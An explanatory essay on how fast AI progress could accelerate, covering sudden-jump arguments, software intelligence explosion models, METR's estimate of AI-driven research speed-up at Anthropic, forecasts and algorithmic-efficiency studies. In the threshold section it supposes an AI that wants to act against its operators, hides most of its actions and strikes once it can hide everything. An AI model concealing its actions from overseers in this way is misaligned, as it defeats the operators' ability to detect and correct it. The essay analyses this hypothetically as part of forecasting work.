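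A third argument for sudden jumps is that machines' skills are uneven. A machine that replaces a person must be good enough at every part of the job, so by then it will be much better than the person at some parts. For example, the first self-driving cars that are safe on every road might be far better than people at noticing bicycles, so cycling could suddenly become safer when they go on sale. AI Impacts answers that the same thing should happen whenever one kind of process replaces another, but such replacements are more common than large jumps. New machines also usually help people with a job before replacing them.

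The argument for a sudden jump is harder to dismiss for language models, which already have more factual knowledge than any person and work much faster. If they lack one essential skill, such as learning permanently from experience, the first system to acquire it would have both strengths from the start.

AI Impacts also finds the arguments from chimpanzees and from cheap copying weak, and it discusses two more:

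- **AlphaZero:** It may have been a jump in playing several games with one program, but AI Impacts hadn't checked whether anyone had been working towards that. One case would also say little about where to expect the next.
- **Feedback loops:** AI that improves AI would speed up its own progress, but feedback loops are common and very rarely run fast and far enough to dominate the world. A quantitative model that predicted very fast growth would make this argument stronger.

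Most of these answers rely on the observation that the argument for a jump would also apply to many other technologies, and those rarely jumped. That is a sensible starting point, but without evidence about AI in particular, it would lead us to expect no jump even if AI were a real exception.

### Thresholds

Yudkowsky's main objection is that a small change in a design can completely change what it does. In 1942, physicists at the University of Chicago built the first working nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite. An hour before it worked, the pile was almost a working reactor but had hardly any output.

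In a nuclear chain reaction, a neutron splits a uranium atom, which releases more neutrons, and some of these split further atoms. If each neutron leads to *k* neutrons in the next generation, one neutron leads to *k*ⁿ after *n* generations. After 10,000 generations, that is about 0.00005 neutrons if *k* is 0.999, and about 22,000 if *k* is 1.001. Yudkowsky thinks self-improving AI could have a similar threshold, above which improvements would compound and below which each improvement would lead to a smaller one until progress fizzled out.

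An AI's behaviour could have a threshold too. Suppose an AI wants to act against its operators and can hide 95% of what it does. It would probably hold back, because it would expect them to catch it. Once it could hide everything, it might act at once. Its ability to hide its actions would have grown steadily, but the operators would see a sudden change.

Yudkowsky also argues that precursors are weak evidence of gradual progress, since people can always find some afterwards. A system with 19 of the 20 ideas it needs may have far less than 95% of the final ability. AlphaGo added only a little to existing techniques, yet it broke the trend in Go. A year before Bitcoin, no cryptocurrency had 95% of Bitcoin's ideas and a tenth of its transactions.

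Christiano answers that his claim is about what earlier systems can do, not which ideas they contain. If an AI could improve itself to superintelligence in a day, he expects that an AI able to do it in a month would have existed years earlier and started the takeoff. This claim could turn out false, so it doesn't depend on choosing convenient precursors in hindsight.

The reactor shows that a slightly worse design doesn't always do slightly less, but crossing a threshold doesn't necessarily make growth fast. Raising *k* from 0.999 to 1.001 barely changes the growth rate, from a 0.1% fall in the number of neutrons per generation to a 0.1% rise. A nuclear reaction can grow quickly because a generation of neutrons lasts a tiny fraction of a second. If a round of AI self-improvement took a month, improvements would take 58 years to double in size at *k* = 1.001, about seven months at 1.1, and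 one month at 2.

A threshold therefore causes a sudden takeoff only if the rounds of improvement are very short or the first system to cross the threshold is already well above it. A large hardware overhang or a single very large algorithmic gain could put a system that far above the threshold. If developers improve their systems in small steps, the first system to cross will be just above the threshold, and the developers may have time to notice.

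Yudkowsky's objection mostly limits where Christiano's argument applies. The argument works well when a weaker system is already worth selling and many companies are trying to improve it, as with coding models, but poorly for an ability that is worth almost nothing until it is complete, especially if few people are funding the work. Most jobs need many abilities, and AI systems will probably reach the necessary level in each at different times, which makes the overall rise in capability more gradual. The exception would be a single ability, such as learning any new task as well as a person can, that suddenly let AI systems do thousands of jobs.

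## The view that automated research will make growth fast without a single breakthrough

AI systems may learn to do AI research, which, unlike other jobs, produces better AI systems when done well. Someone who expects no sudden jumps can therefore still expect progress to become very fast.

Suppose a company's AI researchers make its software twice as efficient. The same chips can then run twice as many AI researchers, or better ones, which find the next improvement. "Software" here means everything apart from the chips: algorithms, training data, fine-tuning and the tools around a model. If each improvement comes sooner than the last, the result is a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI software at an accelerating rate without needing more chips. Eth and Davidson (2025) point out in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that ordinary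 improvements are enough to drive it.

A feedback loop in which AI improves only its own software avoids the wait for chip factories that sceptics often say would hold back even a brilliant AI. But researchers find the easiest improvements first, so each new one takes more work. Progress speeds up only if the AI workforce grows faster than the work that each improvement requires.

### A few rounds by hand

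In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) express this balance as a single number, *r*, the returns to research. Doubling the total research effort ever put into AI software multiplies the software's efficiency by 2ʳ.

If *r* = ½, efficiency doubles only when total effort quadruples. If total effort starts at 1 unit, it has to reach 4, then 16, then 64, so the first three doublings of efficiency take 3, 12 and 48 units of work. The work quadruples from one doubling to the next while the AI workforce only doubles, so each doubling takes twice as long as the one before.

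With *r* = 2, efficiency doubles whenever total effort grows by a factor of about 1.41 (the square root of 2). Each round needs 1.41 times as much work as the last but has twice the workforce, so it takes 0.71 times as long. If the first doubling takes a month, the rounds go like this:

| Efficiency reached | Months for this doubling, *r* = ½ | *r* = 1 | *r* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
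| 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 8 | 4 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 8 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 32 | 16 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Total months | 31 | 5 | 2.8 |

With *r* = ½, the tenth doubling would take 512 months, or more than 42 years, so progress would effectively have stopped. With *r* = 2, the calculation gives infinitely many doublings in the first 3.4 months, which is impossible, so some limit not included in the table would have to end the process. The threshold between these two outcomes is *r* = 1, much like *k* = 1 in Yudkowsky's reactor.

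Real rounds would probably change pace less sharply, because researchers who work side by side duplicate one another's efforts and compete for the same chips. Davidson and Houlden allow for this with a second number, *p*:

**next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(*p* × (1/*r* − 1))**

The table uses *p* = 1. If *p* is ½ and *r* is 2, each doubling takes 0.84 times as long as the one before, so progress still accelerates, but less steeply.

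To estimate *r*, researchers compare how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. Eth and Davidson estimate that the efficiency of language-model software doubles about every six months, a compromise between estimates of eight months for training and 3.6 months for the cost of running a model. If research effort doubled once a year (an invented figure), each doubling of effort would come with two doublings of efficiency, and *r* would be 2. They conclude that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown, which would put *r* above 1.

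But they measured effort by the number of human researchers, while the computing power available for experiments also grew. Some of the progress came from that extra computing power, which a software-only loop wouldn't have. Davidson and Houlden adjust for this, and also for AI researchers becoming smarter as well as more numerous, which has the opposite effect on the estimate. Their range for *r* is 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2, and they put the probability of acceleration at about 60%.

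### How much progress in a year

Davidson had published a broader model in 2023, usually known as the compute-centric model. It included research on chips, growing spending on computing power, and the period when AI can do only part of the research. Partial automation spreads the acceleration out, because progress speeds up well before AI can do all the research. If AI instantly does 80% of a researcher's work and the researcher does the rest, the work goes five times as fast. At 95%, it goes 20 times as fast.

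The 2025 model is narrower. Davidson and Houlden begin at the point where AI can do all the research at an AI company, with 30 AI systems in place of every human researcher, each equally capable and thinking 30 times as fast. That is 900 times as much thinking. They estimate that software progress would go only 2 to 32 times as fast as in 2020–2024, with a median of 8, because of duplicated work and the limited supply of chips for experiments. Their other main assumptions are:

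- Half of recent AI progress came from more compute and half from better software. Compute stays fixed once AI has taken over the research.
- Software can become between 10⁶ and 10¹⁶ times more efficient before it reaches a hard limit. As it gets closer, *r* falls steadily to zero.
- The company never pauses to check that its systems are safe or to let people understand them.
- Each doubling of effective compute keeps improving AI as much as it has in recent years.

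They then ran many simulations with values drawn from these ranges. In about 60% of them, more than three years' worth of overall AI progress happened in less than one year. In about 20%, more than ten years' worth did. For comparison, three years separated GPT-2 from ChatGPT, and another three separated ChatGPT from OpenAI's reasoning model o3.

The three-year figure depends less on runaway growth than the name "explosion" suggests. If software progress becomes eight times as fast and stays at that pace, the company gets eight years of software progress in one year. Software supplies half of overall progress, so this equals four years of overall progress, with no further acceleration. Getting ten years of overall progress in one year is much harder because it takes 20 years' worth of software progress, a ten-billion-fold gain in efficiency. For that, the pace has to keep rising and the limit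 has to be very far off.

At the median *r* of 1.2, the acceleration wouldn't last long. If software can become at most ten billion times as efficient as at the start, *r* drops below 1 after five or six doublings, when it is about 45 times as efficient. Progress would then slow, though it would still be far faster than today's.

Training time is another obstacle, because software can't double in efficiency every few weeks if each new model takes months to train. Eth and Davidson reply that a company can use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training runs, so training time slows the feedback loop but doesn't stop it. If methods become four times as efficient, for example, the company can train a model with twice the effective compute in half the time.

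Davidson and Houlden call the model a "back-of-the-envelope calculation" and have little confidence in the exact numbers. Their figure for the distance to the limit is largely a guess. Holding compute fixed probably makes their estimates too low, since companies would keep buying chips. They also assume that nobody pauses, which makes the estimates too high for any company that does pause.

### Evidence from inside Anthropic

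In late 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models and their risks, gave outsiders their first detailed look at how much AI was speeding up research at a leading company. Its staff spent eleven weeks investigating Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, with the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time. They interviewed some fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that the data covered unreleased models, but METR didn't have unrestricted access to those models or to the company's systems.

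METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

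METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. AI could not yet make major contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, so the speed-up came mostly from people working with AI. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought that models from mid-July might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

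Outsiders cannot fully check these conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The removed material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said it removed the information because it could help other developers move faster.

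*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts that a pseudonymous writer began in 2024, offers another explanation for the scores. OpenAI's progress on the public index also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and nobody attributed that to AI assistants. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025. Anthropic's acceleration could therefore be the same one-off gain from large-scale training in reasoning, a year later. METR's calculation fits this fairly well, since the speed-up falls to 1.4 when it includes models from all developers.

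The public scores aren't enough to determine which explanation is right, and METR's case for crediting AI depends mainly on evidence that Anthropic removed. But a one-off gain in training would leave Anthropic's progress steady at its new pace, whereas a feedback loop should speed it up further over the next year.

If METR is right about the cause, AI must be speeding up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. If compute and better methods used to contribute equally to progress, and compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve about three times as fast to double the overall pace. Better methods depend on researchers' work and on experiments. If these matter equally, the pace at which methods improve rises with the square root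 of the work, so a threefold speed-up takes nine times as much work. Cotra estimates roughly ten, since faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a factor of about 12.

By the same arithmetic, reaching four times the old pace would require methods to improve seven times as fast, which would take 49 times as much work. Cotra thinks the speed-up could still compound very quickly, because each improvement in the models also makes them more useful to researchers.

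Davidson (2026) is more cautious in *Updates from METR report*. He now thinks better models add much more research labour than he had believed, but he is only slightly more confident that extra labour can make up for a shortage of chips for experiments. A doubling of speed rules out the view that labour hardly matters without more compute, but it is compatible with a ceiling at several times today's pace. Some improvements may also appear only in larger training runs, which a fixed stock of chips would not allow. METR saw no clear bottleneck over the next twelve months, but Anthropic removed the analysis behind that finding too. Davidson thinks an explosion has become more likely but "could still go either way".

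### New forecasts

The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, reacted more strongly. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. Roughly, this means that a company would do better with only AI researchers than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will exist before 2028. Less than three months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

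They used several methods. Extending the recent pace in a straight line gives the second half of 2027, and a trend in how much Anthropic's staff say AI helps them gives mid-2028. Their full model, restricted to simulations that match METR's estimate, gives February 2027. The agreement is weaker support than it looks, because most of these methods use data from the same company, and METR's report was the largest single influence on the forecast. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the full model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large speed-up by November, so either the model was badly wrong about the early stages of automation or METR's estimate is too high.

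Christiano, who argued for a gradual takeoff in 2018, now puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if companies don't slow down, according to Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026). He can still hold his main argument, because slightly weaker systems have kept coming first. But if superintelligence did arrive that soon and the economy then doubled within a year, it would be a fast takeoff by his own test.

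Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, disagrees with these forecasts. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), he gives a 10–20% chance that a software-only explosion will happen in the next three years, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Erdil accepts that the loop is possible but doesn't think the evidence justifies much confidence that it would continue through many tenfold gains. In 2025, he and Matthew Barnett doubted that it would continue through more than one tenfold gain. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

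How much Erdil and Forethought disagree depends a good deal on what counts as an explosion. Erdil describes one as something like ten years of progress in six months. Davidson and Houlden's simulations gave only about a 20% chance of ten years of progress in twelve months, even assuming that AI had already automated the research. By that standard they were no more confident than Erdil is. They were much more confident of a smaller acceleration, which could still be the fastest period of progress in the field's history.

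### Whether AI can learn research judgement

The forecasts also depend on AI learning every part of the research. Developers train models most effectively on tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as writing a proof or a program that must pass a test. Much of AI research can't be checked this way. A researcher has to decide which of a hundred ideas deserves a large experiment, and may not learn for months whether the choice was good. If each full-size test takes three months, a company running them one at a time gets four results a year, far too few to train a model by rewarding good decisions.

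Small experiments produce results faster, but someone must first choose what to measure. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) discusses Cindy Wu's objection that this choice is most of the work of building general AI. Researchers have to turn a vague goal into a score that a system can't raise by cheating. An AI that is very good at raising scores may still be unable to choose which ones are worth raising.

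Patel replies that AI research has unusually good measures of progress. Developers can check how well a model predicts text it has never seen, how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game, or how many open mathematical problems it solves. Advances also tend to carry over from one task to another. Researchers invented the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, to improve translation, but it also worked for text and images in general. Patel and a student compared public training data from 2019 to 2026 and found that the gains from better data came mainly from better filtering and machine-written text. Machine-learning researchers can filter and generate text without knowing much about the subjects it covers.

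This answers part of the objection. If good measures already exist, AI can make a lot of progress by testing ideas against them, even with mediocre judgement about which ideas to try. The answer is weaker if the next important advance needs a measure that nobody has thought of. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (2026) expects AI to become superhuman at the engineering side of research within a few years. He argues that this would make experiments much easier, leaving good ideas as the scarce resource, but would not produce models of a dramatically different kind.

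Patel used to think superintelligence was most of a decade away, but in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) he expects AI as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly as early as 2027. He changed his mind partly because of AI's progress in fields where answers are easy to check. Wu asks whether AI research is enough like those fields for the comparison to hold.

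### Why steady growth can look sudden

Suppose AI progress runs at four times its old pace, and the old pace was a tenfold rise in effective compute per year. Effective compute would then grow 10,000-fold a year, or about 2.6% a day. Researchers at an AI company would see many small improvements, but customers who get a new model every six months would receive two years of progress at the old rate each time. If the company kept its best models for its own research for a year, the next public release would contain four years of such progress.

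AI progress may already have sped up on a small scale without a single breakthrough. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that the scores of Anthropic's public models alone could be read as showing a steady pace, apart from one step up when a model called Mythos arrived. When internal models' scores are included, that step becomes part of a general acceleration.

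Governments that track the supply of chips would get little warning either. Many proposed rules apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of compute. A company with much more efficient methods could train an equally capable model using far less compute than the limit. Eth and Davidson therefore want regulators to follow what companies' research and internal models can do, as well as how many chips the companies own.

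People in most other jobs might notice even less. Patel says GPT-6 can solve famous mathematical problems but can't do his video editing. If companies automate AI research before ordinary office work, a video editor could see only modest improvements for years, and then a system that can learn the whole job.

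## How large one algorithmic gain can be, and what it buys

Whether people or AI systems do the research, a jump requires a single method with a very large compute-equivalent gain. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) quotes Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, as saying that leading companies often find gains of about 1.2×, sometimes about 2×, and every once in a while about 10×. If effective compute grows 12-fold a year, as in the earlier calculation, these gains equal roughly four weeks, three months and eleven months of ordinary progress, so even the rare 10× gain would hardly count as a jump.

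A jump of three years or more would need a gain in the thousands. Gundlach and colleagues, mainly at MIT, found evidence that one method eventually brought a gain of roughly that size, but only after years of growth in training compute.

### What the small improvements add up to

In 2024, Ho and colleagues estimated from hundreds of published language models that training methods had become about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for that figure one improvement at a time, using tests called ablations. They took a small modern language model with 3.6 million weights, swapped one component for an older version, and measured how much more training compute it needed to reach the same prediction error.

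Most of the gains were small. A better way of representing word order gave a gain of 1.44×, and a modern optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the network's weights, gave 1.67×. The largest gain, 1.87×, came from moving the step that keeps the network's internal numbers in a manageable range. Changing how quickly the weight adjustments shrink during training made less than 5% difference.

The gains also didn't multiply. Multiplying the separate results, including the switch from an older type of network, predicts a 21.7-fold gain in efficiency, but the complete modern model was only 7.9 times as efficient as the old one. Gundlach and colleagues compare testing each improvement separately to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine would probably run worse there than in a Model T, so the test exaggerates how much the modern engine contributes. The earlier example of twenty 6% improvements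 assumed that they multiply, so it may overstate their combined gain.

Some improvements were too hard to test this way, so the group used published estimates for them. These include better training text and mixture-of-experts designs, in which only a few parts of a large network process each word. Adding these brings the total to about 76×, which leaves a factor of about 290 unexplained.

### Two changes that became more valuable with scale

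Gundlach and colleagues think most of the missing factor comes from improvements that help large training runs more than small ones. The most important is the switch from the LSTM (long short-term memory network) to the Transformer in 2017. An LSTM processes a text one word at a time and keeps a running summary. A Transformer can use all the earlier words directly when it processes each word, and during training it can process the whole text in parallel.

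The group trained both types at many sizes, up to 29 million weights, and fitted a curve to the results:

**avoidable error = *A* ÷ *C*^α**

Here *C* is training compute and *A* is a constant. Avoidable error is the error above a floor that no model can get below, because text is never fully predictable. The exponent α was 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so ten times as much compute cuts the avoidable error by about 19% for a Transformer and 14% for an LSTM. The Transformer's advantage therefore grows with compute. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy error target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extending the curves to the size of typical training runs in 2017 gives a gain of about 77×.

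The other change corrected a mistake in the rules for dividing extra compute between a larger network and more training text. Under the rules that Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020, a developer with ten times the compute would train a network about 5.4 times as large on only 1.9 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues showed in 2022, with a model called Chinchilla, that developers should increase both about equally. The original experiments had used small models, for which the two rules give similar results. By Gundlach and colleagues' formula, the gain from switching to the Chinchilla rule is only about 1.2× at 10²⁰ FLOP, but 3.7× at 1.3 × 10²² and about 7× at 10²³.

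They then estimated the total gain for a typical notable model of 2023, trained with 1.3 × 10²² FLOP:

| Change | Gain | Doublings of efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352× | 8.5 |
| Better balance of network and text | 3.7× | 1.9 |
| Other improvements | 2.6× | 1.4 |
| Total | about 3,360× | 11.7 |

The first two changes supply about 88% of the doublings, which is what "88% in logarithmic terms" means. The total is still 6.5 times smaller than the estimate by Ho and colleagues. Better data, which the table leaves out, may explain part of the difference.

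### How far the line can stretch

An essay in Epoch AI's newsletter shows how a modest gain could become enormous. In an earlier version of the MIT experiments, the Transformer's gain over the LSTM was 6.3× at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26× at 3 × 10¹⁶. If the gain follows a power law, its exponent is

**log(26 ÷ 6.3) ÷ log(30) ≈ 0.42**

and the gain at any other amount of compute is 6.3 × (*C* ÷ 10¹⁵)^0.42. Every hundredfold increase in compute then multiplies the gain by about seven. It reaches about 300× at 10¹⁹ FLOP and about 14,000× at 10²³.

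The last figure is unreliable because it lies a millionfold beyond the data, which stop below 10¹⁷ FLOP for LSTMs. Over that distance, a small error in the exponent changes the result greatly. An exponent of 0.3 would give a gain of about 1,600×, while 0.5 would give 63,000×. Gundlach and colleagues found their own total of 3,360× similarly sensitive. When they changed the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, the total ranged from 485× to 35,860×. With a less careful way of extending the curves, it ranged from 17× to 2.16 million×.

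The LSTM may also have been at a disadvantage. Researchers spent years learning how to train large Transformers, and very few tried to do the same for LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap. Similarly, researchers long thought an older optimiser was inherently worse for Transformers, until others found settings that removed most of the difference.

A rough check at larger scale suggests that the line is too steep. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) estimates a gain of 20× to 50× from results in the original Transformer paper. The Transformers compared were trained with between 3 × 10¹⁸ and 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, and at that scale the line predicts about 180× to 400×. The comparison is loose, because the task was translation and at least one of the rival systems was not an LSTM. Still, an advantage that grows with scale and had reached the hundreds or low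 thousands by 2023 fits the evidence better than one of 14,000×.

### Methods that look bad in small experiments

Sanderson and colleagues, at the University of Chicago, also did training experiments of their own. They wanted to know whether some improvements help at every size while others need a lot of compute, so they trained two small versions of GPT-2 with about 50 million and 110 million weights. A gain below 1 in their results means that the change made training less efficient:

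| Change | Gain in the smaller model | Gain in the larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse attention (each word draws on only some earlier words) | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Multi-query attention (saves memory) | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Layer normalisation (keeps internal numbers in range) | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary embeddings (encode word order) | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Layer normalisation, rotary embeddings and a faster attention program | 3.48 | 1.80 |

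The researchers had predicted that the two attention methods would need scale, and these did improve from harmful to nearly neutral. But they never became useful in these experiments, so their value at large scale is an inference from other work. The methods that were supposed to help equally at every size lost much of their advantage in the larger model. The study can't establish a trend, because it tested only two sizes and stopped training at 50,000 of about 600,000 steps. But it does show that a gain measured on a small model is a poor guide to the gain on a larger one, even one only twice the size.

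Estimates of the gain from mixture-of-experts designs vary widely. Gundlach and colleagues estimate a constant gain of at most 2×, while Sanderson and colleagues estimate 7× to 11×. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, an August 2026 essay, cites two other studies that found the gain grows with compute. One found a gain of 7× at 10²² FLOP, and the other found 20× at 10²⁰ FLOP.

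### How fast methods improve in an ordinary year

The estimate by Ho and colleagues works out at nearly threefold a year, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 64. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* puts the figure at about sixfold. Its researchers first looked at families of models that a developer had trained in the same way at different sizes, to see how much extra compute alone raises a combined capability score. On average, the score rose by 0.168 for each unit of the natural logarithm of compute. Among the best models, scores also rose by 0.297 a year for reasons other than compute. The yearly gain from better methods is then

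**e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6**

But the calculation rests on three families of Llama models, from Meta. One family alone gives about fourfold a year and another about twentyfold.

Parker Whitfill's *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025) describes a problem with any estimate based on historical models. Developers choose how much data to train on, and those with better methods may choose differently. This can make data look less useful than it is, so the estimate credits too much of the improvement to new methods. Experiments that keep the algorithm fixed avoid the problem, and comparing the estimate with them suggests its growth rate may be about nine times too high. Threefold growth a year would then shrink to about 13% a year. The Epoch AI essay, whose writer worked on the original estimate, calls this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

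His best guess is still the tenfold a year mentioned earlier, which includes gains from post-training that most estimates largely miss. Several methods of estimation suggest at least a few-fold improvement a year. Early reasoning models alone brought a gain of about 10× on tests of science and mathematics, although they cost more to run. That gain counts as one of Amodei's very large ones and equals about a year of progress by either measure.

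The result also depends on what researchers hold fixed. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) found that the compute needed to classify 60% of images correctly halved every 7.7 months, while the compute needed for 88% halved about every three weeks. The first rate cuts the compute needed about threefold a year. The second would cut it about 250,000-fold, which is far too high to be a general rate of progress but makes sense for an accuracy that older methods could barely reach.

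When an algorithm's gains grow with scale, measured progress can continue even after invention stops. Suppose a developer trains the same mixture-of-experts Transformer every year and changes only the amount of compute. The curves fitted by Gundlach and colleagues imply that its efficiency would appear to improve by 63% a year relative to an LSTM. It wouldn't improve at all relative to an ordinary Transformer, because they assume that the mixture-of-experts design gives a constant 2× gain. Part of what looks like a steady stream of discoveries may therefore be the growing benefit of the Transformer, which was introduced in 2017.

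Byrnes draws a similar conclusion in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. Amodei guessed in 2025 that the yearly algorithmic gain was about fourfold, which would compound to 16,000× over seven years. Byrnes thinks the core learning algorithm has improved less than tenfold since the Transformer, and he suspects that some gains get counted twice. For example, when a company buys more chips, the share of their power that it can use might fall from 60% to 40% until engineers bring it back to 60%. Counting the new chips as growth in compute and the repair as a 1.5× algorithmic gain would count part of the increase twice. Byrnes admits that he has never trained a language model, and Amodei's company has data that outsiders lack. But ordinary progress from new algorithms alone could well be much slower than figures like Amodei's suggest, and a sudden 10× gain would then stand out more.

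### Better data as the explanation

Another explanation, from Beren Millidge's *most algorithmic progress is data progress*, is that training data has improved. Early developers trained models on lightly filtered web text. Later developers filter it heavily, pay experts to write more, and use other AI models to generate text aimed at particular skills. Most estimates of algorithmic progress include the gains from better data.

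Patel and Han tested this in *pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) by training models on many combinations of training recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. With 10¹⁹ FLOP, switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text gave a 12× gain, and switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe gave 3.7×. Changing both gave about 15× over the six years, or 1.57× a year. Multiplying the two separate gains would give 44×, so this is another sign that gains overlap.

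These results may not hold for the largest models. Careful selection of text helps a small network a lot because it can absorb only so much, but a large one needs more text than strict filtering leaves. Repeating the same text dozens of times works worse than using a bigger, messier collection. Patel and Han also point out that many changes to the network were meant to stop large training runs from failing, a benefit that wouldn't show up in small runs. If so, as models grow, better data matters less and better algorithms matter more.

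In 2026, a developer could match GPT-2, a 2019 model, for $73, about 1/600 of what the original cost. Byrnes guesses that cheaper hardware cut the cost by a factor of 6, better algorithms by 5, software tuned to the chips by 2.5 and better data by 8.

Better data could in principle cause a jump, because a company can add a new collection of text to its next training run as easily as a new algorithm. But collecting expert writing takes time, and the supply of public text to filter is limited. Using text written by a stronger model is the easiest way to get better data, but it mainly helps weaker models catch up. For example, DistilBERT kept 97% of the abilities of BERT, a larger model, with about 3% of BERT's training compute, but this required training BERT first. If most past progress came from data, single large discoveries have been rarer than the yearly rates suggest, which supports the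 gradual view.

### Larger when it arrives, harder to find early

In arguing about overlooked ideas, Ngo assumed that a method might become more valuable as compute grows. The Transformer is the best measured example. The MIT group's curves imply that if everyone had missed it until 2023, then used it with well-balanced data on a typical training run of that year, the first run would have brought a gain of about 1,300× in effective compute. That equals nearly three years of progress at a growth rate of 12-fold a year. Researchers actually found it in 2017, when it was equivalent to having tens of times as much compute, and the rest of the gain came gradually as training runs grew.

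Such a method is harder to find with small experiments. Suppose its gain grows as compute to the power 0.4, and it breaks even with the old method at 10²⁴ FLOP. In a test run of 10²² FLOP, its gain would be about 0.16, so it would look about six times worse than the old method, and most researchers would drop it. In a full training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, it would be about six times better. Only a company that can afford experiments near 10²⁴ FLOP would see it overtake the old method before committing to a full run.

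According to Josephson, Davidson objects that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments. In the example, the gain would rise from 0.06 at 10²¹ FLOP to 0.16 at 10²², and someone who plotted both could guess that the lines will cross. Davidson also notes that algorithmic progress hasn't slowed even though few companies can afford the largest runs. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading company now uses dozens or hundreds of advanced chips, which may be enough to reveal the trend. Both points suggest that the discoverer would probably see a large gain coming over several rounds of testing, while people outside the company would see only the finished model.

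A very large gain is also hard to miss for long. Forethought argues that even a badly built Transformer in 2026 would be perhaps 100 times better than an LSTM, compared with 1,000 times for a well-built one, so somebody would notice. The longer such a method goes undiscovered, the larger its gain becomes and the easier it is to find. An overlooked gain of thousands of times is therefore possible but not very likely, unless the method combines several ideas and fails if any one is missing.

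The same dependence on scale limits what better methods can do when compute stops growing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case:

**capability = min(*A*, *T*) × *T***

*T* is training compute and *A* is the quality of the algorithms. If *T* is 100, raising *A* from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000, and further improvement to the algorithms does nothing until *T* increases. The limit is probably less strict for real methods, but past algorithmic gains also appear to have depended on growth in compute. Using the earlier MIT figures, Forethought puts the gain at 21,400× with the actual growth in compute, but only 155× if compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Most of that 155× comes from the Transformer.

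This weakens the case for a software intelligence explosion, which would have to run on a roughly fixed stock of chips. The Epoch AI writer now thinks such an explosion is less likely than he used to, and puts the chance of a 100,000-fold software gain within a year at about 15%. Forethought thinks the effect could make an explosion more or less likely. If each new level of compute makes different improvements possible, past progress at 10¹⁸ FLOP is a poor guide to what automated researchers might find at today's scale, where few people have had the chance to look.

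### What a gain buys in ability

The *Rosetta Stone* figures give one way to convert compute-equivalent gains, which don't directly measure how much more a model can do, into capability scores. A compute-equivalent gain of *G* adds 0.168 × ln *G* to a model's score. For comparison, the best models' scores rose by about 0.55 a year. *Rosetta Stone* also links the scores to time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that it completes about half the time.

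Greenblatt gives a second conversion in Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, where he explains the estimate that he used against Byrnes: once AI systems match top people, a tenfold gain in effective compute adds about 1.2 standard deviations of ability within a profession. It also lets a company run three times as many copies, each 1.25 times as fast. The table combines the two conversions:

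| Compute-equivalent gain | Progress at the frontier's earlier rate | Length of task it can do | Rise in human standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.5 months | 1.5 times as long | 0.4 |
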